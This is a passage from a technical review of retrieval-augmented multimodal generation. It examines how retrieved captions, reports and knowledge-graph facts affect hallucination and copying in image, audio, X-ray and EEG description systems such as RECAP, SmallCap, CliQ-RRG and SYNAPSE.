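Retrieval should help most with inputs that a model's training didn't cover. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this with *RECAP*, an audio captioner similar to SmallCap but with CLAP in place of CLIP.

The researchers trained and tested RECAP on two standard collections, AudioCaps and Clotho, which differ in subject and style. When tested on the same collection it was trained on, RECAP did about as well as the best earlier systems. On Clotho, for instance, its CIDEr score was 39.8, compared with 39.2 for the best earlier system. The table shows the results when RECAP was trained on one collection and tested on the other.

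| Trained on | Tested on | Best earlier system | RECAP, captions from the training collection | RECAP, captions from the test collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | Clotho | 19.2 | 19.5 | 33.2 |
| Clotho | AudioCaps | 21.1 | 19.1 | 35.9 |

RECAP's scores did not improve when it retrieved captions from the collection it was trained on. They rose by 70% or more, without retraining, when it retrieved captions from the new collection's training portion, which excludes the test clips. A store of over 600,000 captions worked equally well, but it also included captions for clips from both collections. Text about the right kind of material helps, and retrieval makes it easy to supply by swapping one store for another.

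These scores are now dated. DRCap, the later audio system, also used retrieved captions, but its training caused a copying problem that had to be solved first.

As with SmallCap, part of RECAP's gain must come from matching the style of the references. The accuracy of RECAP's captions is less clear. Ghosh and colleagues present four difficult clips as examples of its strengths. One is a recording of a croaking frog, but none of RECAP's four captions mentions a frog.

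### Words that most of the exemplars share

In an example from Li, Li and colleagues, SmallCap mentioned an elephant that wasn't in the photograph when three of the four captions in its prompt mentioned one. It didn't mention an elephant when it described the same photograph without any captions in the prompt.

To find out how common this is, they defined a *majority word* as one that appears in more than half of the retrieved captions, ignoring common words such as "the" and "with". They then gave SmallCap three captions at a time. In one condition, two captions matched the photograph well and the third was retrieved for a random other image. In the other, only one caption matched and two were retrieved for the random image.

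When the two matching captions agreed on a word, it appeared in SmallCap's caption 86.5% of the time. When the two unrelated captions agreed, the figure was 20.8%. A word that two matching captions share usually describes something in the picture, so the first figure doesn't prove copying. The second is better evidence, though it probably overstates the problem a little, because shared words include common ones like "man", and many photographs contain a man. Still, SmallCap followed the unrelated captions in up to about a fifth of cases, even though it also had the photograph and a matching caption to contradict them.

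The researchers also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to each word of the output. Majority words contributed more than other words in the captions, especially when the same word appeared in the output. This is consistent with the model copying them, although such estimates are indirect.

The remedy described earlier, training on captions drawn at random from the seven most similar, made SmallCap less sensitive to poor matches. Replacing the top four captions with the last four of the seven lowered the CIDEr score by 3.0 points under the original training but by only 0.6 under the new training. The score also rose from 68.3 to 71.1 on the hardest part of NoCaps, a collection of photographs with objects that the COCO captions don't cover. Always keeping the single best caption and drawing the other three at random raised it slightly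 further, to 71.5.

However, the new training hardly reduced copying. The next table shows how often majority words appeared in the captions people wrote for COCO photographs and in SmallCap's captions.

| Captions in the prompt | Human captions | SmallCap | SmallCap with varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.7% | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 86.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 91.0% | 96.7% | 96.6% |

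SmallCap used these words more often than the people who had looked at the photographs. With four captions, the gap is 5.7 percentage points, so in at least that share of images the model used a shared word that the human captions lacked. Some of those words may still have been true of the picture. The gap was almost the same after the new training, which seems to have made SmallCap better at handling a bad set of captions but not much less likely to repeat the words they share.

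*Cross-modal Clustering-based Retrieval for Scalable and Robust Image Captioning* (You, Sasaki and Kadowaki, 2025) changes the search instead. Its system, CODIRET, divides the stored captions into clusters of similar meaning. It finds the four clusters closest to the image and takes one caption at random from each, so the prompt no longer contains four versions of the same sentence. The rest of the system follows SmallCap.

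The CIDEr score rose from 74.4 to 76.3 on NoCaps but fell from 119.7 to 119.5 on COCO. You et al. acknowledge that when the nearest captions are all good, replacing some of them with more distant ones mostly adds noise. In one of their examples, most of the retrieved captions mentioned a "bird" and one mentioned a "goose". The ordinary system wrote "a white bird", while CODIRET wrote "a white goose", which is more specific.

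It is doubtful whether variety caused the improvement. CODIRET also retrains the search encoder to bring photographs and their captions closer together. When the researchers removed that step and kept the clustering, the NoCaps score fell to 72.4, below SmallCap's. They did not test the retrained encoder without clustering, so a better match between images and text could account for the whole gain. They found less repetition among the captions CODIRET retrieved, but did not measure how many words the model copied from them.

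### Which details carry over?

SmallCap's captions are short, so a copied error is usually a single object, but a medical report has much more text to copy. Idoko and colleagues found that 95% of the reports LLaVA wrote with exemplars contained at least eight consecutive words that were in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's. None of the reports it wrote without exemplars did, so standard medical phrasing can't explain the overlap. The longest copied passage in a report was typically 17 words, and the longest in any report was 70.

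The copied passages included the position of a catheter, a large goitre "as seen on prior CT" and the absence of a right breast. If a patient's X-ray closely resembles those of people with a common disease, it is reasonable to guess that the patient has it too, but not that the patient has had the same surgery as one of them. A doctor who reads about another person's surgery in a patient's report may doubt the patient's history or suspect that someone has mixed up the files.

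Exemplars are therefore more likely to help when the search compares findings instead of general appearance, and when the program can take a single finding without the rest of the report. They can also help more when the model is weak or the material is unfamiliar to it, as long as the stored exemplars cover that material. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit may be close to zero for a well-trained model on familiar images, and retrieving whole reports still exposes such a model to every detail of another patient's case.

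## Do knowledge-graph facts reduce errors?

A general fact isn't about any particular patient, so it can't introduce another patient's surgery into a report. It can still lead to errors, and the risk depends largely on the type of fact.

*Identifying* facts are about one particular thing, such as who built the landmark in a photograph, and a program can use them only after it has identified that thing. *Typical* facts are about what usually goes together, such as mushrooms and forests.

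### What each sort of fact can do

Suppose a model describes a photograph of Lalbagh Fort in Bangladesh as "an old fort in Delhi". If the program recognises the building, it can retrieve the triple (Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka), which is true of the building in the picture, and the model can use it to correct the city. This makes the description more factual but not more faithful, because the photograph may not show which city the fort is in.

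If the program mistakes the building for the Red Fort, the graph's facts will support the error because the Red Fort really is in Delhi, and they may add a builder and a date. Even if the program identifies the building correctly, the search can miss the right fact. On *MKG-RAG-Bench* (2026), a test of retrieval from graphs that contain images and text, a text search placed only 27.9% of the relevant triples among its top five results. A method that combines several searches reached 29.7%.

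A typical fact can't settle what is in a particular picture, only make one description more probable than another. Suppose a photograph shows a mushroom against a blurred background that could be a forest floor or a lawn. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{forest}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{lawn}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{forest})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{lawn})}\times\frac{P(\text{forest})}{P(\text{lawn})}$$

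Facts about what is typical concern only the last fraction, the prior odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of mushroom photographs show forests and 30% show lawns, and that a background like this one is four times as likely in a lawn photograph as in a forest one. The odds of forest to lawn are then 1/4 × 7/3 = 7/12, so the chance of a forest is 7/19, or about 37%, and "lawn" is the better guess.

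A model trained on millions of captions has probably already learned that mushrooms are common in forests. If the prompt also contains (mushroom, AtLocation, forest) and the model treats this as new evidence, it in effect counts the 7/3 twice, so the ratio becomes 49/36 and the chance of a forest rises to 58%. The model now makes the worse guess, even though the fact is true and the picture hasn't changed. Language models can make the same mistake without carrying out this calculation explicitly.

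A typical fact can also make an earlier error harder to notice. If a model mistakes a garden ornament for a mushroom, the description "a mushroom on a patio" is odd enough to make a reader look again. A fact about where mushrooms usually grow can lead the model to write "a mushroom on the forest floor" instead, which wouldn't seem odd.

*Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, uses an image of a cat sitting next to a half-full bowl to illustrate a benefit of knowledge graphs. An object detector finds a cat, a bowl and a white liquid. The graph supplies the fact that cats drink milk, and the caption changes from "A cat and a bowl" to "A cat drinks milk from a bowl." The new caption is livelier, but it says the cat is drinking when it is only sitting there, and the liquid may not be milk.

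Ordinary tests can easily miss this problem because most photographs show typical scenes. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) argues that models can answer many benchmark questions correctly just from which things usually appear together. Its test therefore uses images that each contain something counterintuitive.

### Captions of landmarks

*Beyond Generation* (Hossain, 2025) provides the most direct test of identifying facts. A small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, first writes a caption. Software then picks out the names in the caption and looks up each one in a hand-made graph of landmarks. If a name has no exact match, the software takes the entity with the closest embedding, and flags the name as a possible hallucination if the match scores below 0.85. The model then receives the matching facts and corrects its caption.

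Landmarks in the graph made up 60% of the dataset. Another 20% were landmarks missing from the graph, although it contained related entities such as their cities. The rest were other or ambiguous scenes. On 100 test images, the number of hallucinated names fell from 55 to 38. Hossain reports this as a 31.8% reduction, but the counts give 30.9%.

This improvement is partly circular because the study mainly measured agreement with the graph rather than with the photograph. A name counted as hallucinated if it was absent from the graph, matched too weakly or could not be verified. Replacing names with ones from the graph would therefore tend to lower the count, even if some of the new names were wrong. The correct name of a landmark missing from the graph could also count as an error. Hossain annotated the names by hand as well, which may have caught some of these cases. But the program never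 compares the facts with the photograph, so a caption that names the wrong fort can pass if that fort is in the graph.

Hossain also compared three ways of writing the facts. The hierarchical version nests them, so "capital of Bangladesh" appears under "Dhaka", which appears under the fort. Entity accuracy is the share of names that the system correctly matched or rejected. People rated coherence from 1 to 5.

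| Format | Entity accuracy | Claims verified | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 72.3% | 68.5% | 4.2 |
| Hierarchy | 78.1% | 73.2% | 4.1 |
| Bullet points | 65.7% | 61.8% | 4.3 |

Nesting may help with location errors, as Hossain suggests, because it shows which city belongs to which country. But the bullet points contain much the same information as the triples and scored almost seven points lower. The test used one small model and few images, so differences of this size could easily change in another test.

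### Medical facts and chest X-rays

A graph of general medical knowledge contains facts about typical cases, not about the patient in the new X-ray. In *CliQ-RRG*, Raghaw, Dar and colleagues (2026) built one from about 5,000 documents on chest imaging. One of its triples links cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, to an enlarged heart outline on the image.

CliQ-RRG first drafts a report, and a classifier predicts which diseases the X-ray shows. The program then scores each entity $v$ in the graph:

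$$S(v)=\alpha\cos(\text{draft},v)+(1-\alpha)\,L(v)$$

$L(v)$ is 1 if the classifier predicts the disease related to $v$ with enough confidence, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between $L(v)$ and the entity's similarity to the draft. With $\alpha=0.5$, an entity with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.8 if the classifier predicts the disease and 0.3 if it doesn't. The program starts from the ten highest-scoring entities, follows the graph for up to two steps and appends the facts it finds to the draft. A language model then turns the result into yes-or-no questions with answers and a short summary.

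The facts therefore tend to support whatever the classifier has predicted, right or wrong. If the classifier wrongly predicts an enlarged heart, the program is more likely to retrieve facts about enlarged hearts. The classifier's F1 score was only 0.505.

*R2GenKG* (Wang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to help build a graph of 2,477 entities and 37,424 triples from radiologists' reports, and kept the most frequent relations. A network turns about 300 of the entities into embeddings, which the language model receives along with the image, so the facts never appear as text in the prompt. Every X-ray gets the same part of the graph, although the system can give more weight to whatever fits the image.

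The next table shows what each graph added. The two systems used different X-ray collections, so only rows for the same system are comparable. Precision is the share of findings in the generated report that are also in the radiologist's report, and recall is the share of the radiologist's findings that the generated report includes.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
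| CliQ-RRG, no graph | 0.542 | 0.565 | 0.553 | 0.247 |
| CliQ-RRG, with graph | 0.601 | 0.621 | 0.610 | 0.283 |
| R2GenKG, no graph | 0.315 | 0.224 | 0.260 | 0.101 |
| R2GenKG, with graph network | 0.346 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 0.104 |

The full version of R2GenKG also retrieves stored image features for each disease, which raises F1 slightly further, to 0.292.

Both graphs improved the clinical scores, and precision rose along with recall, so the systems weren't simply listing more diseases. But both ablations compared the generated statements with radiologists' reports, not with the X-rays. It is also unclear whether the CliQ-RRG reports that Raghaw and colleagues scored include the appended facts. If they do, a fact that names a disease could be scored as a finding.

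Adding more facts did not always improve scores. R2GenKG's BLEU-4 score fell from 0.106 with 300 entities to 0.100 with 400, slightly below its score without a graph. CliQ-RRG's F1 rose from 0.589 to 0.610 when the program followed the graph for two steps instead of one, but fell to 0.595 with three. Raghaw and colleagues attribute this drop to irrelevant anatomical associations.

The choice of starting entities mattered even more. Without starting entities matched to the case, CliQ-RRG scored 0.548, no better than without a graph. (This figure is from the paper's results table; its text gives 0.591.) The benefit therefore seems to come from fitting the facts to the patient, which the program does using the draft and the predicted diseases. Some of the gain may come from repeating those predictions in the prompt. This would also help explain why general medical knowledge made no real difference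 to the brain-scan reports in PerFact, described earlier.

Raghaw and colleagues also asked a senior radiologist to check 500 of CliQ-RRG's question-and-answer pairs. The radiologist judged 467 fully acceptable, 31 clinically acceptable and 2 hallucinated. The 31 "clinically acceptable" pairs included one with a finding on the wrong side of the body, one with the wrong severity and two with errors about timing. The radiologist compared the pairs with the reference reports, not with the X-rays, and did not rate a version without the graph. The 0.4% hallucination rate is therefore not evidence that the facts reduced hallucination.

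### Everyday facts

Another experiment changed how the program chose the facts. *MMCOMET* (Kim, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) links pictures to facts from ATOMIC2020, a graph of everyday knowledge about objects, events and people. Models had to choose the best explanation for a question about an image, given either no facts, facts from the text-only graph, or the same number of facts from the graph with pictures.

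| Model | No facts | Text-only facts | Facts linked to pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 65.3% | 62.7% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 72.1% | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| InternVL3, 38B | 73.8% | 74.1% | 75.3% |

Text-only facts lowered accuracy for two of the three models, while facts linked to pictures raised it for all three, though by at most 1.5 points. The text-only facts did more harm on questions where a model gave its two best answers almost equal probability. Extra knowledge ought to help most on these questions, but a small change in the probabilities can also change the answer.

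Kim and colleagues warn that carelessly added knowledge can introduce noise in tasks that depend mainly on perception, and they built a component that leaves facts out when it predicts they will do harm. This selective approach seems sensible for describing signals, where much of the task is perception.

Typical facts can lower accuracy in text tasks too. In *Beyond Textual Context*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested two models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Adding graph facts as plain text lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 70.8% for Qwen1.5-14B and from 78.6% to 70.8% for Llama2-13B. The researchers attribute the drop to redundant text. After training on the task, the models did about equally well with and without the facts.

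On TruthfulQA, another test, the same untrained models gave answers that shared more words with the reference answers when the models received facts. Qwen's ROUGE-1 score, which measures overlap in single words, rose from 0.194 to 0.223. The two tests use different questions, so the results don't directly conflict, but someone who looked only at the overlap scores would have concluded that the facts helped. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle irrelevant facts better.

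### Do models use the facts correctly?

Even a relevant fact helps only if the model uses it correctly. In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found hallucinations in an average of 29.65% of answers from systems whose prompts included retrieved triples.

The study tested three systems on three sets of questions. In Think-on-Graph, the language model explores the graph step by step. StructGPT gives the model tools for reading the graph, and Readi has the model propose a path through the graph and revise it if no such path exists. Two people labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. An answer counted as hallucinated if any of its statements contradicted or was unsupported by the retrieved triples or the known facts.

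For one question, the model had to name a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc. The triples in its prompt showed that the company sponsored MarketMakers and that MarketMakers was a business conference. The model instead chose Dealmakers Expo, another event the company sponsored, guessing from the name that it was "business-focused".

A single bad sentence was enough to count a whole answer in the 30%, and some errors may have occurred because the search missed the necessary triples, so the figure does not show how often models ignore retrieved facts. The researchers also did not label answers generated without triples, so the figure cannot show whether retrieval raised or lowered the error rate. The choice of model matters too. In a follow-up test with Readi on the GrailQA questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 69.2% correctly and the much larger Qwen3-235B answered 77.0% correctly.

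In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) tested models on a simpler task, in which the prompt always contained the right facts. The models had to turn a few triples into text and add nothing. Two of them, T5-large and T5-Gemma2, had been trained for the task. The others, such as GPT-5 mini and Nemotron-3-Ultra, received only instructions and three examples. Two more language models, acting as judges, checked each text for unsupported facts, wrong names and wrong relations.

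On WebNLG17, a standard collection, the judges found a problem in 2% to 10% of the texts from the prompted models and in 12% to 23% of those from the trained ones. The trained models also got worse faster as the number of triples grew. For T5-large, the error rate found by one judge rose from 8% with one or two triples to 26% with four or more. Yet T5-large had the highest score on BLEU, which measures overlap, at 58.6 against 55.5 for the best prompted model, even though it made more errors.

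Priyanka and colleagues also checked 110 texts each from T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra by hand. They found problems in 14 of T5-large's texts and 9 of Nemotron's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of T5-large's problems were wrong names or reversed relations, which the judges usually caught. All nine of Nemotron's were plausible additions. The judges caught only one of the two models' twelve additions, so the low error rates for prompted models are probably underestimates.

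The additions that the judges caught in the full collection were small changes of meaning. For example, the relation "club" became "plays for", and "largest city" became "county seat". If a description turns a general fact into a claim about the picture, a judge that compares the text only with the triples may well miss the change, so the claim needs checking against the picture.

### Are graphs better than passages?

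A fair test of Agrawal and colleagues' case for graphs over documents would take the facts and passages from the same sources and give the model prompts of equal length. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) used the same sources for both, but its prompts differed in length.

One study used 5,848 articles about Latin American culture from Spanish Wikipedia, each with one multiple-choice question. A language model converted the articles into a knowledge graph. Qwen2.5-3B then answered the questions using either passages from the articles or material from the graph. The study used a small model because it would not be able to answer most of the questions unaided.

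| Material given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Most similar triples, as text | 75.6% |
| Part of the graph, as text and trained embeddings | 89.7% |
| The same, from a graph built with hints from the questions | 91.4% |
| Five passages | 93.4% |

Passages did far better than plain triples. The trained graph system came close to passages, but its network had learned from other questions in the same collection, while using passages required no training. When the model received the same part of the graph as text alone, accuracy was only 73.1%, so most of the graph system's advantage over plain triples came from the trained embeddings.

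Poulenard and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to details lost when the articles were converted to triples. Building the graph with hints from the questions preserved more of the relevant details and reduced the gap to two points, which supports this explanation. The true loss may be larger, because a partly relevant triple can help a model rule out wrong options in a multiple-choice test without stating the answer.

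The passages also used more than three times as many prompt tokens (words or parts of words) as the graph, about 2,814 against 875. Fewer than two full passages would fit into 875 tokens, so the graph might win at equal length. The questions also favoured passages, because each could be answered from one article, and graphs should be most useful when an answer combines facts from several. The trained graph system still won clearly on food, with 93.0% against 87.4%. The researchers think that passages about food share so many similar words that the search often returns the wrong passages.

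*Integrating Chain-of-Thought into Generative Retrieval* (2026) reports a result more favourable to triples. Document search worked almost equally well with the full text and with only the triples extracted from it. On two sets of questions that require several facts, triples did slightly better, by 2.2% and 1.0%. But this experiment measured whether the search found the right document, not whether a model could answer from the triples. A few triples may identify an article but leave out the detail that a question asks about.

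An encyclopedia passage could supply the same identifying facts about a recognised landmark in a photograph as a knowledge graph, with more detail but a longer prompt. Triples are easier to check individually, and a program can remove a false one without rewriting the rest. The choice of format matters less for facts about what is typical, because a passage on where mushrooms usually grow is no better evidence than a triple of where the mushroom in a photograph is growing.

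## What happens when a model describing brain recordings gets both?

In *SYNAPSE*, Murhekar and Mishra (2026) asked language models to describe a photograph they couldn't see, using an EEG from a person looking at it. They gave the models exemplars and knowledge-graph facts in the same prompt, then removed each in turn.

Nobody can tell by looking at an EEG that someone saw a daisy or a piano, so the researchers compared each description with a caption of the photograph. This comparison can identify wrong descriptions, but it can't show that a correct one is faithful, because the system may have got the answer from something other than the brain's response to the photograph.

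Most of the experiments use recordings that Spampinato and colleagues published in 2017. Six people looked at the same 2,000 photographs for half a second each, with 50 photographs of each of 40 kinds of object. The recordings came without captions, so for *Thought2Text*, Mishra, Shukla and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a sentence about each photograph. One human annotator accepted 98% of the sentences and another accepted 96%.

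### From a brain recording to a sentence

The first steps come from an earlier system, *SENSE* (Murhekar, Liu and colleagues, 2026). An encoder turns the half second of EEG into an embedding. Training moves this embedding towards CLIP's embedding of the photograph and teaches the encoder to predict which of the 40 kinds of object the person saw. A small network then adjusts the embedding so that it can be compared with words, and SENSE picks the 15 closest from a list of 1,210. It gives these words, their similarity scores and the predicted object to a frozen language model, which writes a sentence of 8 to 20 words.

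Most of the 15 words are wrong, and SYNAPSE tries to remove some of them with ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts. The program looks for links between the words and ignores any link with a confidence weight below 1. Let $V$ be the set of words and $\deg(v)$ the number of links between word $v$ and the others. The filter keeps $v$ if

$$\frac{\deg(v)}{|V|-1}>0\quad\text{or}\quad\operatorname{rank}(v)\le 5$$

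A word's rank is its place in the encoder's list, which starts with the closest word. The fraction is above zero if the word has even one link. The second condition keeps the encoder's five top-ranked words.

Suppose the photograph shows a tent in fog. To keep the example short, the list has only seven words and the filter protects only the top two. The words and links are invented.

| Rank | Word | Linked to | Fraction | Kept? |
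|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tent | camping | 1/6 | yes |
| 2 | violin | – | 0 | yes, because of its rank |
| 3 | camping | tent | 1/6 | yes |
| 4 | spoon | – | 0 | no |
| 5 | pizza | cheese | 1/6 | yes |
| 6 | fog | – | 0 | no |
| 7 | cheese | pizza | 1/6 | yes |

The filter rightly drops the spoon, but it also drops the fog, which is in the picture. It keeps pizza and cheese because they are linked to each other.

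Next, a fixed template converts at most five of the links into sentences, using only relations such as AtLocation, UsedFor and PartOf. In this example, the sentences might be "A tent is used for camping" and "Cheese is part of pizza." Both ends of every link are already in the word list, so the facts give the model relations between its words but no new objects.

The program finds exemplars by comparing the recording's embedding, before the adjustment, with those of all the training recordings. It takes the captions of the two closest recordings.

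The prompt contains the captions, the remaining words, the facts and the predicted object with the encoder's confidence in it. It presents the captions as guides to sentence structure, although Murhekar and Mishra acknowledge that the captions can also reveal what kind of object the person saw. It describes the words as "denoised" and "common-sense validated", and tells the model to favour concepts that both the words and the facts support. This wording seems unwise because, in Baek and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3 handled unhelpful facts better when the prompt said only that the facts might be meaningful.

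### Does the filter help?

Filtering raised the share of listed words that matched the reference caption from 14.58% to 16.92%, but it lowered recall, the share of the caption's words that were in the list, from 20.44% to 17.38%.

These percentages correspond to about 2.2 correct words out of 15 before filtering and roughly 1.9 out of 11.1 afterwards. The filter dropped 3.9 words on average, of which about 0.3 were correct. It therefore removes mostly wrong words, but about five in six of the words that reach the language model are still not in the caption. (Some of them may be true of the picture anyway.)

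Murhekar and Mishra also tried a stricter filter that did not protect the top five words. It dropped 5.0 words on average, and GPT-4o-mini's ROUGE-1 score fell from 31.7 to 30.8. The other three language models' scores also fell. No experiment gave the models the full prompt with unfiltered words, so it is unclear whether filtering improves the descriptions.

SENSE, which uses unfiltered words, can be roughly compared with a prompt containing only filtered words and the object label. With GPT-4o-mini, SENSE scored 30.6 and the filtered prompt scored 28.0. With LLaMA-3-8B, SENSE scored 12.6 and the filtered prompt scored 25.3. The two prompts also differ in other ways, including the similarity scores that SENSE provides, so the filter may not be responsible for either difference.

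### Removing one part at a time

The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for each version of SYNAPSE on the 2017 recordings.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 31.7 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 32.2 |
| No exemplars | 31.6 | 32.7 | 29.8 | 32.2 |
| No facts | 30.9 | 32.3 | 29.1 | 32.0 |
| No object label | 31.6 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Filtered words and object label only | 28.0 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 29.2 |
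| Randomised | 20.9 | 21.3 | 19.4 | 23.1 |

With GPT-4o-mini, removing the exemplars lowered the score by 0.1 points and removing the facts lowered it by 0.8. Removing both lowered it by 3.7 points, compared with the 0.9 or so expected if the two contributed independently.

The likely explanation is that each can provide much of the information the other does. Suppose the words include "piano", "black", "room" and "floor". A caption such as "A black grand piano in a living room" indicates how the words fit together, and so does the fact that pianos are found in rooms. Either one gives the model enough information to arrange the words sensibly, which it lacks when it has neither. Removing one component measures only the contribution that the remaining ones can't replace, so someone who looked only at the second and third rows might wrongly conclude that both were useless.

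The facts may matter slightly less than the table suggests, because part of the 0.8-point drop could come from a confusing instruction. The published prompt for the version without facts still includes an instruction to favour concepts supported by the "common-sense relational constraints", which it no longer contains.

Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. Murhekar and Mishra tested only whether the best version for each model was significantly better than the second best. It was not for GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. For Gemini, the version without exemplars was significantly better on ROUGE-1, so retrieved captions can also lower the score of a model that already writes good captions.

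The randomised prompt keeps one correct word, fills the other 14 places with random words and replaces the exemplars with random captions. It scores much lower, so the prompt's layout alone can't account for the results. But it changes the words and the exemplars together, so it can't show how much each contributes. It also doesn't test whether the words depend on the EEG. Jo and colleagues tested this in earlier EEG systems by feeding them noise, but Murhekar and Mishra did not feed noise to their encoder.

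Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote both the references and the exemplars, so some of the overlap may only be shared style, as with SmallCap. Murhekar and Mishra advise using the scores to compare systems within this set-up, not to measure agreement with human descriptions.

### Fluent sentences with the wrong content

A language model also rated each description from 1 to 5 for fluency and adequacy. With the full prompt, GPT-4o-mini averaged 4.79 for fluency and only 1.37 for adequacy. That adequacy average could mean that 37 descriptions in 100 got a 2 and the rest got a 1, or that about nine in 100 got a 5 and the rest got a 1.

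Exemplars and facts hardly changed the adequacy rating, which was 1.31 with the filtered words and object label alone. SENSE scored 1.40 with the same language model. *Thought2Text*, which trains a connecting layer between the EEG encoder and the language model, got the same ROUGE-1 score as SYNAPSE with LLaMA-3-8B (30.0) but a higher adequacy rating (1.58 against 1.35). The comparison between systems is a little uncertain because Murhekar and colleagues name GPT-5 as the judge for SENSE, while the SYNAPSE paper names GPT-5-mini in one place and GPT-5 in another. Still, the ratings don't suggest that SYNAPSE conveys more of what the person saw than the other systems do.

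The results are worse on a second dataset, THINGS EEG2, which covers 1,654 kinds of object. The encoder's training data included five photographs of each kind, and the test used a sixth. Every version of SYNAPSE and SENSE got an adequacy rating of 1.0.

Exemplars nevertheless appeared to matter a great deal to one model. Without them, LLaMA-3-8B's ROUGE-1 score fell from 20.3 to 15.2, while the scores of the other three models changed by at most 0.3. Looking at ROUGE-1 alone, one might conclude that the exemplars helped LLaMA describe the photographs. But its adequacy was at the minimum with or without them, so they probably taught it only how such captions are worded. A score of 20.3 isn't much of an achievement either, since the randomised prompt got 19.4 from the same model on the 2017 recordings. (The datasets differ, so this comparison is rough.)

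The same thing happened with Qwen2.5-7B. Its ROUGE-1 score on THINGS EEG2 rose from 9.4 with SENSE to 21.8 with SYNAPSE, and its fluency rose from 2.0 to 4.2, but its adequacy stayed at 1.0.

### How a daisy became a pizza

One test photograph shows a daisy. The encoder predicted a mushroom, and the words left after filtering were "pizza", "mushroom", "pepperoni", "cheese", "white" and "yellow". Qwen2.5-7B generated the description "A pizza with mushrooms and cheese on a white table."

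The filter looks for words that don't fit with the others, but pizza, pepperoni and cheese support one another in the graph, and mushrooms are a common topping. The filter also can't add words, so it couldn't restore "daisy" or "flower".

SYNAPSE works best when wrong words are unrelated to the rest, like "spoon" in the earlier example. But the program chooses all 15 words for their closeness to a single embedding, so even the wrong ones tend to be related to one another. An embedding near "pizza" is probably also near "pepperoni" and "cheese". If those words are wrong, the filter treats a single mistake as three words that support one another. If the links between them also become facts in the prompt, the mistake gains still more support. Qwen followed the prompt, and it's hard to see how any writer could have described a daisy from those words.

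Murhekar and Mishra present a photograph of a mushroom as a success for the filter. They write that it removed the stray words "daisy" and "flower", but their table of words left after filtering includes both. This is unsurprising, since a daisy is a flower and the two words are likely to be linked. The final description, a yellow mushroom in a green forest, is good because the language model left the flowers out. The object label, which was correct this time, probably helped.

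Unrelated words can cause a different kind of error. For a photograph of a hand holding a coffee mug, the words included "car", "convertible", "mug" and "coffee". The model described a green convertible driving down the street with a mug on its dashboard, even though the encoder had correctly predicted a coffee mug. Murhekar and colleagues call this *semantic drift*, where the model generates a scene that fits all the incompatible words.

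The daisy photograph also appears among SENSE's examples, where the words decoded from EEG include "mushroom", "grow", "white" and "forest". From these, Gemini wrote, "A white mushroom grows on the forest ground." The words may differ because they came from another person's EEG. SENSE uses no knowledge graph, so a language model evidently doesn't need retrieved facts to build a typical scene around a wrong object.

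### Could the right caption be among the exemplars?

Six people saw each photograph in the 2017 dataset, so a photograph has up to six recordings, all with the same reference caption. If one recording is in the training data and another is in the test data, the search for exemplars can return the test recording's own reference caption.

According to Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, the original split prevents this by keeping all recordings of a photograph in the same set. It uses 1,600 photographs for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Mishra and colleagues write that they used this split.

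However, they report 7,959 recordings for training, 1,994 for validation and 1,987 for testing, which is almost exactly four to one to one, whereas the split that Palazzo and colleagues describe would be eight to one to one. Murhekar and Mishra use the same training and test counts and write that the split is by trial, which normally means by individual recording.

If individual recordings were assigned at random in those proportions, then for any test recording, each of the other five recordings of the same photograph would have a 2/3 chance of being in the training data. The chance that none of them was would be about $(1/3)^5$, or 1 in 243, so nearly every reference caption would be available as an exemplar. It is unclear from the papers whether this happened, but anyone with the data could check by comparing the photographs in the training and test sets.

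Even if the captions were available, the search probably didn't find them often, because removing the exemplars barely changed the scores. Losing a copy of the right answer should have lowered them sharply. The encoder could still have benefited from training on other people's EEGs of the same photographs.

Even with a clean split, the training data would still give some help. All 40 kinds of object appear in both the training and test sets, so if the search finds any other photograph of a piano, its caption will probably mention a piano. THINGS EEG2 also uses the same kinds of object in training and testing, although the test photographs are new.

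### Did the encoder recognise pictures or moments in time?

Keeping the photographs apart would also leave a more serious problem with the 2017 recordings. They used a *block design*, in which each person saw all 50 photographs of one kind in a row over 25 seconds, then a blank screen for 10 seconds, then the next kind. EEG drifts slowly for reasons unrelated to what a person sees, such as electrical changes in the skin. A program could therefore learn what the EEG was like during the piano block and label anything from those 25 seconds as a piano.

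In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li, Johansen and colleagues argue that this is what happened. An earlier version of their paper, *Training on the test set?* (2018), reports that the original classifier identified the kind of object correctly in 93.7% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing. It still reached 92.9% with a randomly chosen millisecond of EEG, so it evidently did not need to follow the brain's response over time. When the researchers removed the slow frequencies, accuracy fell to about 32%.

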